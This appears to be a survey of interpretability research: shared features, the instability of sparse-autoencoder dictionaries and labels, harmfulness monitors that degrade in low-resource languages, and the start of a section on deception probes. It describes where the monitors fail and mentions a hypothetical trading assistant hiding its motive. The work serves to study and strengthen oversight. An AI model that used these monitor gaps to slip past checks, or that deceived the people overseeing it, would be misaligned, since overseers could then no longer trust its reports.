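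Dehaene and Naccache say that information enters the brain's workspace in an all-or-nothing way and competes for space there. Their main reservation, in their first draft, was that the paper hadn't shown this in the model. The experiment with mixed countries is partial evidence of all-or-nothing entry, but the part of the activation outside the J-space switched almost as sharply, so the sharp switch isn't peculiar to the J-space. To test for competition, Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think about a concept and solve an arithmetic problem while copying a sentence. The answer to the problem appeared in the lens in 72% of trials, compared with 95% when arithmetic was the only extra task. Two concepts coexisted easily when there was no arithmetic. Dehaene and Naccache accept that this points to a limited capacity, but say it's unclear whether the limits resemble those in humans.

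Anthropic invited this commentary, and the commentators exchanged several rounds of questions with the research team while the paper was still changing. Anthropic published it with two others in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). One of these, by Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, includes an independent replication of some of the findings on a model with public weights, so at least part of the result isn't specific to Claude. Anthropic has released code for the lens, and the interpretability site Neuronpedia hosts a version for open models.

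It's still unclear how the J-space depends on a model's size. On 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, swaps succeeded 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 but 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether much smaller models, like those in most studies of shared features, have a comparable workspace.

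## Can a shared feature be identified uniquely and labelled correctly?

Two analysts can split the same activation into different lens vectors and read different concepts from it. With sparse autoencoders (SAEs), a similar problem arises earlier, during training, because each run learns its own dictionary. Suppose an auditor finds a feature that is active on "small", "petit" and "小", then trains a second dictionary on the same model and can't find the feature there. The feature may have been an accident of the first run, or the second dictionary may represent the same activations with different features. Even a feature that appears in every run can be labelled incorrectly.

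### Why many dictionaries fit the same activations

Training rewards an SAE for reconstructing activations from a few active features. This objective doesn't measure whether the model uses those features, and quite different dictionaries can score equally well on it.

Suppose a model represents the time of day as a point on a circle, like the hand of a 24-hour clock. One dictionary has directions for midnight, 8 a.m. and 4 p.m., and rebuilds any other time by mixing the two nearest directions. It rebuilds 2 a.m. from midnight and 8 a.m. Another dictionary has directions for 4 a.m., noon and 8 p.m., and rebuilds 2 a.m. from 8 p.m. and 4 a.m. Both rebuild every time exactly, with at most two active features. But each direction in one dictionary is 60 degrees from the nearest direction in the other, a cosine similarity of only 0.5. An analyst using the second dictionary would report a "noon"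 feature, and an analyst using the first would say the model doesn't have one.

Chance also affects which dictionary an SAE learns. An SAE starts with random weights, and training improves them in small steps until no small step helps. Training can stop at many different points, and the starting weights largely determine which one it reaches.

### How many features does a second run find again?

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small open model. They used the same eight billion tokens in the same order for both and changed only the random seed, which sets the starting weights.

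To compare the dictionaries, they matched each feature in one with exactly one feature in the other to maximize the average cosine similarity. They did this separately for the encoder and decoder directions. They counted a feature as common to both runs if it had the same match both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42% of the roughly 32,000 features met these criteria, compared with 30% for a dictionary of 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B.

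Adding more runs reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine seeds, about 35% of the features in a Pythia dictionary still had no counterpart in any of the other eight dictionaries. Some of these features had sensible meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its assigned partner in another dictionary responded to characters inside longer words, and the two had a cosine similarity of about 0.10.

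These percentages depend on how the dictionaries were trained as much as on the model. Paulo and Belrose found that agreement was lower with larger dictionaries and higher with longer training. Agreement was also higher for SAEs that penalise the total strength of their features than for TopK SAEs.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and, for each feature, counted how many of the other runs contained a feature with a similar decoder direction. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and 10% reappeared in at most 5%. The unstable features mostly responded to rare surface details, such as fragments of words. Removing them did little damage to the reconstruction, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones to compensate for how rarely they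 are active.

The unstable features together occupied much the same region of activation space in every run, as the two sets of clock directions do, so they weren't pure noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with 100 invented features in 32 dimensions, where 20 of the features lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly each time, but a feature found in the plane had about a one in four chance of reappearing in another run.

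In GPT-2, however, the region is much larger than a plane. By one measure of effective dimension, the unstable features fill about 60% of the space, compared with 80% for the stable ones. Finding such a large region again is weaker evidence of hidden structure than finding the same plane again. The researchers say this mechanism may not explain every unstable feature.

Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee reproducible features either. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B on 5 million to 50 million tokens and compared them with one trained on 500 million. The dictionaries trained on less data preserved the model's predictions almost as well. But under a matching rule like Paulo and Belrose's, only 2% of features in one kind of dictionary matched those in the 500-million-token dictionary after 5 million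 tokens, and 29% after 50 million.

A weak match can be meaningless. In one example, a feature for medical topics was matched with a feature for mathematical expressions and code. Two of the three example pairs also have the same position in both dictionaries, which is very unlikely unless the runs started from the same random weights. If they did, runs with different seeds might agree even less.

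### Several circuits for one behaviour

Circuits have the same problem, and it is clearest in small networks, where researchers can check every possibility. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained tiny networks on logical functions such as XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. A network could compute XOR by checking that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true, or by checking for "A but not B" and "B but not A" and accepting either. Both methods always give the same answers, but through different intermediate steps.

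Méloux and colleagues listed the possible subnetworks of a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, and tested which ones computed XOR perfectly by themselves. Many did, and there were several valid interpretations of what the neurons in each one represented.

The researchers also worked in the opposite direction, starting from a candidate algorithm and looking for its steps in the network. They changed an intermediate value in the algorithm and made the corresponding change in the network. The algorithm passed only if both then gave the same answer every time. Both algorithms they tried passed, each in several places in the network.

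When an analyst finds one circuit for English and another for Chinese, the model may contain both circuits in both languages, and the search may have returned a different one each time. Similarly, finding the same circuit in both languages doesn't rule out other circuits that also produce the answer. This risk is real in language models, since Li and Subramani found that two methods gave quite different circuits for the same task.

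It's hard to say how common this is in large models. XOR has only four possible inputs, which rule out few explanations. A language model handles far more varied inputs, which should rule out more. But it also has vastly more components that could form a circuit, so nobody can list all the candidates.

### What identifiability theorems guarantee

A quantity is identifiable if the data and stated assumptions leave only one possible value for it. The way a language model computes probabilities partially guarantees identifiability for its last layer.

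As in the formula behind the logit lens, the score of token t on prompt x is u_t · h(x). The difference between two log probabilities is then

log p(t) − log p(s) = (u_t − u_s) · h(x)

Now take a second model, with output vectors u′ and activations h′(x), that gives the same probabilities on every prompt. Its differences must be the same, so

(u_t − u_s) · h(x) = (u′_t − u′_s) · h′(x)

This holds for every pair of tokens. Choose as many pairs as an activation has numbers, and stack the differences of output vectors as the rows of two matrices, L and L′. This gives L h(x) = L′ h′(x), and therefore

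h(x) = A h′(x), where A = L⁻¹L′

The matrix A is the same for every prompt, so the two models' final activations are equal up to a linear map. The proof assumes that activations have the same number of dimensions in both models, that the output vectors are varied enough for L and L′ to be invertible, and that the two models' probabilities match exactly, which never happens with separately trained models.

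If the probe w · h′ detects French text in one model, a probe along another direction detects it equally well in the other model, because w · h′ = w · A⁻¹h.

But the result barely constrains individual features. A can be any invertible matrix, including one that sends (1, 0) to itself and (0, 1) to (1, 1). Two perpendicular features in one model would then have a cosine of 0.71 in the other. The proof doesn't identify any directions as the real features, and it doesn't cover the middle layers, where most sharing between languages seems to occur. It also compares two models on the same prompts, so it can't show that one model gives similar activations to an English sentence and its French translation.

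Proving that individual features are unique requires stronger assumptions. Ghosh and colleagues prove that two SAEs trained on different amounts of data will converge on the same features, apart from their order, as the data grows. They assume that all the best dictionaries contain the same features and that training gets close to one of them. The clock example violates the first assumption, and the second is doubtful because real training can stop at many different points. The theorem therefore gives conditions under which features would be unique, but researchers still have to check whether a particular model meets them.

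### Are the reproducible features just neurons?

Neurons are less subject to this ambiguity. A feed-forward layer applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so rotating the neurons' activations would change what the layer computes. Dictionary features that match single neurons therefore at least correspond to something definite in the model.

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (October 2026), Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 openly available transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. They found many "neuron features", which are transcoder features whose encoder and decoder directions both closely match those of one neuron, typically with a cosine above 0.6 or 0.7. These were usually a minority of the dictionary, but they were active so often that they made up more than half of all feature activations in late layers.

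They also trained pairs of transcoders with different seeds on one layer of Gemma 3 4B. Neuron features made up 78% of the features that recurred in the smallest dictionaries, which had 32,000 entries, and 48% in the largest, which had a million. About 22,000 features recurred in the largest dictionaries. Making the dictionary about 30 times larger only slightly more than doubled the number of features that an analyst could expect to find again with a different seed.

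The other features seem to owe much to their random starting directions. In one TopK transcoder, their median cosine with those directions was still 0.48, while neuron features had moved almost completely away from theirs. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared how the layer and the transcoder respond to small changes in the input. Agreement was about 0.3 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and neuron features alone accounted for essentially all of it. The remaining features reached only about 0.05. They help to rebuild the layer's typical outputs, but they don't respond to changes as the layer does.

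That is a reason to be cautious about attribution graphs, which rely on transcoders. But it doesn't overturn the finding of an antonym circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, because Lindsey and colleagues tested the circuit's main steps by intervening on the original model. The analysis of cross-layer transcoders, the type they used, was also only preliminary.

The results don't show that neurons are the right features either. A neuron's strongest activations were about as easy to interpret as a transcoder feature's, but its weaker activations often mixed several meanings. Some useful features also weren't single neurons. When Gemma translated the Russian word for "red", three neurons with mixed meanings were active, while the transcoder had cleaner features for "red" that combined two to four neurons. The study used mostly English text, so it's unclear how many features shared across languages are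 neurons.

### One dictionary for several models

Another way to get reproducible features is to make several models use the same dictionary from the start. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, September 2026) did this for four models of about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families.

Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but a given feature number, for example 500, is supposed to mean the same thing in all four. During training, all four models process the same passage. The method rescales the models' feature scores so that no model dominates, adds them up for each feature, and keeps the features with the highest totals for all four models. Half the time, the selection uses only one randomly chosen model's scores, so that the dictionary also works when only one model is available. Each model's features are then used to reconstruct its own activations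 and those of the other three.

The shared dictionary explained 96.6% as much variance as separate SAEs did. Features from Qwen could explain 73.8% of the variance in Llama's activations, compared with 78.5% for Llama's own features. When each model selected its features independently, the same feature's strength was also much better correlated between models than when separate SAEs were trained and their features matched afterwards. The researchers could freeze the dictionary and add a new model by training only an encoder and decoder for that model.

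Much of this agreement comes from the training, which penalises a dictionary whose features can't be carried from one model to another. The agreement shows that the four models have enough in common for one dictionary to describe them well, but not that the dictionary is unique. A run with a different seed might produce another that works equally well. Agreement produced by training also calls for caution because training Bogdanov and Huang's dictionary for similarity between languages often failed to make its features interchangeable. SharedSAE's practical benefit is that people can label a feature once and reuse the label on several models, provided the label is right.

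### How automatic labels are written and scored

A dictionary can have millions of features, so language models write most of the labels. The labelling model reads the passages that activate a feature most strongly and writes a short description, such as "adverbs that express frequency".

Detection scoring is a common way to check a label. A language model gets the label and a set of new passages, and predicts which ones activate the feature. Paulo and Belrose used 100 passages that activated the feature and 100 that didn't, so guessing would be right about half the time. The average score was 0.72, and a quarter of the labels scored below 0.62.

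A label can score highly and still describe the feature poorly. If the 100 inactive passages are about unrelated subjects, "words about size" could score as well as "smallness", because the passages wouldn't test whether the feature distinguishes "small" from "large". If all 200 passages are in English, the score can't show whether the feature is active in Serbian. Because the label is based on the strongest activations, it may describe only a small and unusual part of what the feature responds to.

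A feature can get a good label even when the model has learned nothing. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a version of GPT-2 with random weights. Labels for the features could still get high detection scores, probably because even a random network responds differently to different words, and a label can describe those differences accurately. But few of the features reappeared with a new seed, so testing a feature's stability as well as its label would catch a failure that label scores alone would miss.

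Stability and label quality tend to go together in a trained model. In GPT-2, stable features had better labels on average, and their labels more often mentioned phrases or grammatical roles than word fragments. GPT-5 classified features as stable or unstable with 88% accuracy from their labels alone. An auditor with only one dictionary could use a feature's label as a rough warning that the feature may be unstable.

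### Do labels hold in Serbian?

A simple rule converts Serbian from Cyrillic to Latin letters, so an experimenter can change a sentence's script without changing its words. Karne used this to test whether features and their labels carry over to a language and a script with less training text.

The study used 300 sentences from news, textbooks and travel guides, with professional translations into Russian and Serbian. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote paraphrases, and native speakers corrected 4% of the English ones, 9% of the Russian ones and 29% of the Serbian ones. Karne then ran each text through Gemma-3-27B and recorded which SAE features were active at the last token.

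Karne found that changing only the script of a Serbian sentence left most of its active features in place, with an average Jaccard overlap of 0.73 across layers. That overlap covers all active features, but the ones that mark a language depend much more on its script.

To isolate meaning, Karne compared English sentences with Russian paraphrases, which differ in language, script and wording. Averaged over all layers, the overlap was about 0.34 for matching sentences, well above the 0.13 for unrelated ones. The overlap for matching sentences peaked at 0.57 in the best layer, but comparing that peak with the 0.13 average would overstate the difference.

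#### The label test

For the second part, Karne chose features that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase. Their labels came from Neuronpedia, a public website for looking up features. A language model then removed any feature whose label described a language or surface form, such as punctuation, instead of content. Karne counted a miss whenever a remaining feature was inactive on another version of the same sentence.

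| Text tested | Layer 16 | Layer 31 | Layer 40 | Layer 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English paraphrase | 14.8% | 9.2% | 9.1% | 7.3% |
| Russian original | 16.6% | 13.7% | 15.6% | 15.4% |
| Serbian, Latin script | 20.8% | 20.4% | 22.2% | 25.6% |
| Serbian, Cyrillic script | 21.3% | 22.6% | 25.9% | 34.6% |
| Unrelated English sentence | 78.5% | 81.6% | 94.0% | 94.7% |

The miss rate for English paraphrases fell from 14.8% to 7.3% in the deeper layers, while the average for the two Serbian scripts rose from 21.1% to 30.1%. At layer 53, features missed Serbian about four times as often as reworded English. The pattern was the same when a different model wrote the labels. In the much smaller Gemma-3-1B, the Serbian miss rate reached 54%.

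Karne suggests that the amount of training text explains the order. Serbian makes up about 0.2% of Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages, and most Cyrillic text online is Russian. This explanation is plausible, but the study had no figures for Gemma's training data. The tokenizer also splits Serbian into more pieces in Cyrillic than in Latin letters. Karne found that this difference explained only about 3% of the variation in feature overlap between the scripts. However, that check averaged over all layers, and the gap in misses appears mainly in the deeper ones.

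#### How far the design supports the result

Choosing features that were active in English and Russian has two opposite effects. Features that work in two languages should be more likely than most to work in a third, so typical features may do even worse in Serbian. But the choice also favours English and Russian in the comparison. Every feature had already been active on an English sentence before Karne tested it on a paraphrase of that sentence, and on a Russian paraphrase before the test on the Russian original, but none was chosen for being active in Serbian. Part of the fourfold gap therefore comes from the selection, and choosing features in English and Serbian and then testing them in Russian would show how much.

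The difference between the Serbian scripts doesn't have this problem, since neither script was used in the selection. If anything, selecting on Russian should have favoured Cyrillic, which did worse. This makes the script difference the most convincing result in the study.

Reading only the last token also limits what can be concluded from a miss. A feature for athletes could be active at the word "skier" and inactive by the end of the sentence, and a monitor that reads every token would still catch it. In deep layers, the last token's activation is also strongly related to what comes next, which will usually be in the same language as the sentence, so features could differ more between languages at that position than elsewhere. Karne repeated the overlap measurements averaging over all tokens and got the same order of results, but reports no such check for the misses.

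The biggest problem is that many labels don't fit the sentences their features were active on. A feature labelled "social media platforms" was active on a sentence about how well tigers climb and swim, and one labelled "grains and cereals" was active on a sentence about drinking water before bed. The filter checked that a label described some kind of content, but not that the sentence had that content. If "social media platforms" were an accurate label, the feature should have been inactive on the tiger sentence in every language, so the error would be that it was active in English and Russian, not that it was inactive in one Serbian script.

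The miss rates therefore measure how consistently features respond to the same sentence in different forms, but they are a poor estimate of how often accurate labels fail in Serbian. A better test would start with sentences that clearly match the label, translate them, and check every token. It would also check sentences that don't match. This test could also show whether Karne's suggested remedy of writing labels from examples in several languages works.

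### Which uses need a unique feature?

A monitor doesn't need uniquely identified features, because it only has to make reliable predictions in every language where people will use it. Two dictionaries with different features could support equally good monitors, and a probe works without any dictionary.

Interventions need somewhat more evidence, but swap tests and suppression can show that an edit works without proving that the feature is unique. A reference atlas of features can also work as a shared convention, even if its features are not unique, as long as everyone uses the same dictionary and its entries keep predicting the same things.

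Uniqueness matters for conclusions about what a model contains. Searching one dictionary can't support the claim that a model has no feature for deceiving users, because each dictionary misses interpretable features that others find. Nor can it support the claim that English and Swahili share 40% of their features, because the percentage would change with the dictionary. The most demanding claims are about why a model acted, for example that it refused a request because it recognised a danger and not because it matched a keyword. If two circuits explain the refusal equally well, the auditor has to find a case where they predict different behaviour and test the model on it.

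## Does a harmfulness monitor built in English work in other languages?

A monitor for harmful requests reads a model's activations while the model processes a request, scores the request, and raises an alarm if the score is above a set threshold. For a monitor built from English requests to work in another language, such as Swahili, harmful requests in that language have to score both higher than harmless ones and high enough to raise the alarm.

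### From average activations to an alarm

The usual method is to find a harmfulness direction. A researcher runs harmful and harmless requests through the model and records the activation h(x) at the last token of each request x, at one layer. If μ_H is the average activation for harmful requests and μ_N the average for harmless ones, the direction is

v = (μ_H − μ_N) / ‖μ_H − μ_N‖

and the score of a new request is

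s(x) = h(x) · v

The alarm goes off when s(x) is above a threshold, which the researcher sets using requests that people have already labelled.

Suppose that in English, harmful requests score 6 on average and harmless ones 0, and that both sets of scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 3 catches 99.9% of the harmful requests and flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. In a low-resource language, the averages are 2.5 and −1, with the same standard deviation. The AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores, is still about 0.99. But the average harmful request now scores below 3, so the monitor catches only 31% of them. A threshold of 0.75, halfway between the new averages, catches 96% and flags 4% of harmless requests.

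In this example, the direction still separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and only the threshold needs to change. Resetting it may take very few labelled requests. If the researcher has one harmful and one harmless request in the new language and sets the threshold halfway between their scores, the threshold will fall between about 0.04 and 1.46 two times out of three. Anywhere in that range, the alarm catches at least 85% of harmful requests and flags at most 15% of harmless ones.

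### Is harmfulness readable when the model doesn't refuse?

In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) argue that real models behave much like this example. They gave three open models harmful requests in 23 languages and measured how often the models refused. They counted languages that make up more than 1% of Common Crawl as high-resource and those below 0.1% as low-resource. The six low-resource languages were Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba.

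| Languages | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Average refusal of harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 high-resource | 85.6% | 94.5% | 83.5% | 87.9% |
| 7 medium-resource | 74.4% | 92.5% | 69.8% | 78.9% |
| 6 low-resource | 28.8% | 70.3% | 32.5% | 43.9% |

Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, judged the responses under instructions to count garbled or irrelevant text as a failure to refuse. Some of the fall in refusals may therefore come from incoherent answers rather than harmful ones. On the other hand, when people checked 600 responses in low-resource languages, most disagreements arose because GPT-4o-mini had labeled a response a refusal and the human hadn't, so the true refusal rate may be even lower.

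Aziz and colleagues then tested whether the models' activations still separated harmful requests from harmless ones. They computed one direction from all ten high-resource languages, so this isn't strictly a test of an English monitor. The AUROC was above 0.85 for most languages and far above chance even for the weakest. Harmful requests in low-resource languages tended to score lower, as in the invented example, and thresholds set on high-resource languages were often badly placed, especially for Qwen and Llama. One or two examples each of harmful and harmless requests in the target language often moved the threshold into a useful range.

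Aziz and colleagues also built a classifier that uses ten directions instead of one. They rated it by F1, which combines the share of harmful requests caught with the share of flagged requests that are harmful. Averaged over different numbers of calibration examples, it scored about 0.90 for Gemma, 0.82 for Qwen and 0.72 for Llama in the low-resource languages. A monitor that flagged every request would have scored 0.70, because the test set for each language had 572 harmful requests and 500 harmless ones. The classifier was clearly useful for Gemma, but for Llama it was barely better than flagging everything.

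An auditor with no labelled requests in a language may be able to use some from another language instead. For Gemma, classifiers trained with examples from one low-resource language scored 0.908 on average in the others, compared with 0.912 in the same language. For Qwen, the figures were 0.792 and 0.843. Examples from related languages didn't consistently work better than examples from unrelated ones, though six languages are too few to rule out such a pattern.

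### What easy negatives leave untested

The harmless requests came from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions for an assistant. Researchers call such examples easy negatives because they differ from the harmful requests in topic and vocabulary as well as in harmfulness. A direction that mostly represented whether a text mentions weapons or crime would therefore separate the two sets well. It would probably also work in other languages, since a model can detect the mention of a bomb with only a rough understanding of the sentence.

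Aziz and colleagues also tested their monitors on two other collections of harmful requests, one translated by native speakers and one written or edited by Indonesian speakers. The best monitors for Gemma had balanced accuracies (the average of the accuracies on harmful and harmless requests) of 0.933 and 0.902, so the main result is less likely to depend on machine translation of the harmful requests. But the harmless requests still came from Alpaca, so this test has the same weakness. The errors were concentrated in categories such as privacy leaks and misleading information, which Aziz and colleagues describe as less directly worded than requests about weapons or illegal acts. The score may partly depend on alarming words, which would explain this pattern.

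A stricter test uses hard negatives, which are harmless requests that resemble harmful ones on the surface. Many researchers take them from *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), which contains 250 safe questions in English, such as where to buy a can of coke or how to kill a Python process. Röttger and colleagues wrote them to find models that refuse too much, and an early version of Llama 2 fully refused 38% of them.

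In September 2026, critics of Aziz and colleagues' conclusion used XSTest to test English-trained probes in nine other languages. With easy negatives, they got the same result as before, with AUROCs above 0.98. They then replaced the harmless requests with XSTest questions and measured how much the AUROC fell in Qwen2.5-7B:

| Languages | Average loss of AUROC with hard negatives |
|---|---|
| English | 0.003 |
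| High-resource | 0.017 |
| Medium-resource | 0.042 |
| Low-resource | 0.276 |

A loss of 0.276 leaves an AUROC of roughly 0.7. The AUROC was lowest in Amharic, at 0.561, which is close to guessing. A second model, Aya Expanse 8B, showed a similar pattern. The critics concluded that testing only easy negatives can't establish that a harmfulness representation survives translation.

If they are right, moving the threshold won't fix the monitor. Suppose that in the invented low-resource language, harmless requests with alarming words score 1.5 on average, while harmful ones still score 2.5. The AUROC between them is 0.76. The recalibrated threshold of 0.75 now flags 77% of these harmless requests. A threshold of 2 would flag only 31% of them, but it would catch only 69% of the harmful requests. The auditor would need a different direction, or a model that understood the language better.

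### How strong is the evidence from hard negatives?

The main weakness is translation. The critics translated the XSTest questions by machine, and 50 of the 250 are safe only because of a homonym or a figure of speech. A translation system might render "killing time" in Amharic with a verb that only means killing a living thing. The result would be a strange question about killing, and a higher score from the probe might be correct.

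The critics checked their translations by translating them back into English and counting how many short strings of letters matched the original. After the critics adjusted for this score, languages with fewer resources still lost more, with a partial correlation of 0.70 (p = 0.03). A comparison of Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese, whose translations scored about the same, also suggested that translation quality was not the cause. But this check can miss the errors that matter most here. A word-for-word Amharic translation of "killing time" may turn back into perfect English even if no Amharic speaker would understand it as intended. Having native speakers correct the questions would address this problem much better than any automatic score.

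There are also only nine languages in three groups, so one bad result can change a group's average a lot. Amharic's AUROC fell by more than 0.4, well above the average drop for low-resource languages.

When the critics also accounted for how many tokens the model needs per word, a language's resource level no longer had a statistically significant effect. With so few languages, the two are nearly impossible to separate, because tokenizers usually split words into more pieces when they have seen little text in a language. A lack of training text may even worsen results by causing heavy splitting, in which case adjusting for splitting would remove part of the effect that the critics wanted to measure. Hindi didn't fit the trend, so splitting can't be the whole explanation. Whatever the cause, an auditor who has to monitor Amharic mainly needs to know whether the monitor fails.

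The description of the test set is also confusing. The critics say they used XSTest's "contrast prompts" and call them benign, but XSTest's contrast prompts are 200 *unsafe* questions. Röttger and colleagues made them by slightly changing the safe ones, for example from killing a Python process to killing a person. If the critics had used these as their harmless examples, a monitor that correctly detected harm would have seemed to fail. They probably used the 250 safe questions, because the English AUROC hardly changed, but this isn't conclusive because a probe could also separate two collections by their style.

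### Are these negatives hard in English?

Results in *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) suggest that style matters a lot. Schwarz worked only in English and trained classifiers on harmful requests from the standard AdvBench collection and harmless ones from Alpaca. One classifier used only the words and word pairs in the text, not a language model's activations. It separated new AdvBench requests from XSTest's safe questions with an AUROC of 0.976. So wording alone is enough to distinguish the two sets well, even though XSTest may be hard for a model that has to decide whether to refuse. One difference in style is that all XSTest prompts are questions, while AdvBench requests are mostly commands.

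The critics' probes may therefore have done well in English partly by using such cues. If those cues disappear in Amharic, the AUROC would fall sharply even if the model represented harmfulness about equally well or badly in both languages. The drop would still show that the monitor is unreliable in Amharic, but it would be weaker evidence that the model represents harmfulness in English and not in Amharic.

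To test harder cases, Schwarz collected pairs of requests on the same topic, one harmful and one legitimate, such as spreading a piece of malware and analysing it during an authorised investigation. Schwarz computed a harmfulness direction for each of five open models and set each monitor's threshold to catch about 95% of harmful AdvBench requests. In the main set of 70 pairs, the monitors caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests but also flagged 69% to 99% of the legitimate ones. At the same thresholds, they flagged at most 1.2% of XSTest's safe questions.

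The harmful request still scored higher than its partner in 83% to 93% of pairs. But a harmful request on a mild topic could score lower than a legitimate request on an alarming one, so no single threshold worked for all pairs, and the AUROC was only 0.70 to 0.86. Even when Schwarz chose new thresholds using other matched pairs, the average of the two error rates was 23% to 33%.

Much of this seems to come from the training examples rather than from a limit of the activations. Classifiers that Schwarz trained on matched pairs from the start reached an AUROC of at least 0.98 on unseen pairs in three of the models. A classifier based on word counts also reached 0.955 after training on such pairs, so the wording must still contain clues. The high scores therefore don't prove that the classifiers recognise harmful intent, but they do suggest that an auditor should include hard negatives when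 computing the direction, not only when testing it. Nobody has yet shown that this helps in low-resource languages.

A monitor that fails on hard negatives in Amharic may also fail on them in English. The missing experiment is to translate matched pairs of safe and unsafe questions, have native speakers correct the translations, and test the same monitor on the English and translated versions. XSTest already contains suitable pairs, because most of its safe questions have an unsafe counterpart.

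### A direct conflict over Amharic

Native speakers did correct the prompts in a study by Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*. They translated harmful requests into Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, and measured how much of the English difference between harmful and harmless requests remained in each language. If r_en is the average harmful activation minus the average harmless one in English, and r_ℓ is the same difference in language ℓ, the share that remains is

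(r_en · r_ℓ) / (r_en · r_en)

In the invented example, the gap between the averages shrinks from 6 to 3.5, so the share would be 58%. Oppong and colleagues found much less at layer 16:

| Model | Amharic | Hausa | Swahili | Twi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 2.1% | −0.6% | −7.4% | 3.7% |
| Llama | −7.4% | −1.6% | 27.3% | 5.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | −1.2% | 1.0% | −1.1% | 8.6% |

A small positive share doesn't necessarily make a monitor useless, because scores can be close together and still be in the right order. But a negative share means that harmful requests scored lower on average than harmless ones, so the AUROC would normally be around 0.5 or below. The negative shares for Amharic in Llama and Qwen therefore conflict with Aziz and colleagues' finding that even the weakest low-resource results were far above chance.

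The two groups used different prompts, and Oppong and colleagues computed the direction from English alone, while Aziz and colleagues pooled ten languages. They also used different layers, but in Qwen these were only one apart, so the choice of layer is unlikely to explain the conflict there. The choice of readout can also matter. In Mistral, a probe that Oppong and colleagues trained on English gave Swahili requests fairly high harmfulness scores, although the difference of averages pointed slightly the wrong way. Running both methods on both sets of prompts would show which of these differences is responsible.

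Oppong and colleagues also had native speakers rewrite the requests to suit local culture. The rewritten requests differed from the harmless ones in almost the same direction as the literal translations did, with cosines of 0.95 to 0.996. This suggests that cultural wording isn't the main problem. However, they subtracted the same harmless average in both cases, so anything that distinguished those harmless requests from all the others, such as their topics, would make the two directions look alike.

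They conclude that the models understand the requests but don't connect them to the English safety mechanism. Their evidence for understanding is uneven. Mistral gave a coherent Swahili answer to a harmful request, which suggests that it understood. But native speakers rated the models' comprehension of these languages as weak or mixed in most cases, and Qwen often produced corrupted script in Amharic. Oppong and colleagues acknowledge that their results are correlational and that the Amharic measurements are probably distorted because the text is split into so many tokens. A model that barely understands Amharic would represent little of a request's harmfulness, which would also explain the critics' result for that language.

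### What recalibration can and can't repair

Aziz and colleagues revised their paper on 5 October 2026, but the new version doesn't mention XSTest or the September criticism. In the conclusion, which is more cautious than the title, they write that a complete absence of harmfulness information can't explain many of the failures, and that scores can weaken as well as shift. The hard-negative results don't contradict this, but they do count against the stronger claim in the abstract, that the calibration, not the representation, fails to transfer.

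Both problems probably exist. The scores do shift for requests in low-resource languages, and a few examples can correct for that. But correcting the threshold only restores the distinction that the direction already makes, which may be closer to "alarming topic" than to "harmful request". The size of each problem seems to vary by model and language. Gemma may need little more than a new threshold to separate dangerous topics from everyday ones, while Qwen probably needs much more for Amharic.

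An auditor also needs far more examples to check a threshold than to set one. To be 95% confident that a monitor misses fewer than 5% of harmful requests in a language, they would need to test it on about 59 harmful requests, and it would have to catch them all. They would need a similar test on harmless requests, including many that look harmful. Translated English requests may not be enough for either test, given the problems with figures of speech.

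The right threshold also depends on how rare harmful requests are. Aziz and colleagues calibrated with equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, but in ordinary use nearly all requests are harmless. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, the recalibrated monitor in the invented example would raise about 41 alarms per 1,000 requests, and only one would be correct. That may be acceptable if each alarm leads to a second, more careful check, but an alarm alone would be a poor reason to block a user. Hard negatives would cause even more false alarms.

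## Does a truth or deception probe trained on one task work on another?

A probe trained on lies about capital cities is useful to an auditor only if it also detects more important lies, such as a trading assistant hiding why it bought a stock. Researchers have built three related kinds of probe. Truth probes detect whether a statement is true, and lie probes detect whether a model is stating something it believes to be false. Deception probes are meant to detect whether a model is trying to make someone believe something false, which it could also do with true but misleading statements.

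A task-independent feature for lying would separate dishonest replies from honest ones whatever the topic, wording or reason for lying. Training data rarely isolates such a feature. Suppose a researcher tells a model to lie, and it writes "The capital of France is Lyon". Unlike the honest answer, this reply is false, is less likely to appear in ordinary text, and follows an instruction to lie, perhaps in the tone of a fictional character. A probe could rely on any of these differences. If all the training statements are about cities and none contains "not", the probe may also fail on other topics or on negated statements.

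### Early evidence for and against a truth direction

Marks and Tegmark (*The Geometry of Truth*, 2023) found evidence that sufficiently large models represent the truth of simple statements linearly. But other probes from this period failed badly on negation. Levinstein and Herrmann showed that some probes misclassified even negated versions of the statements they were trained on.

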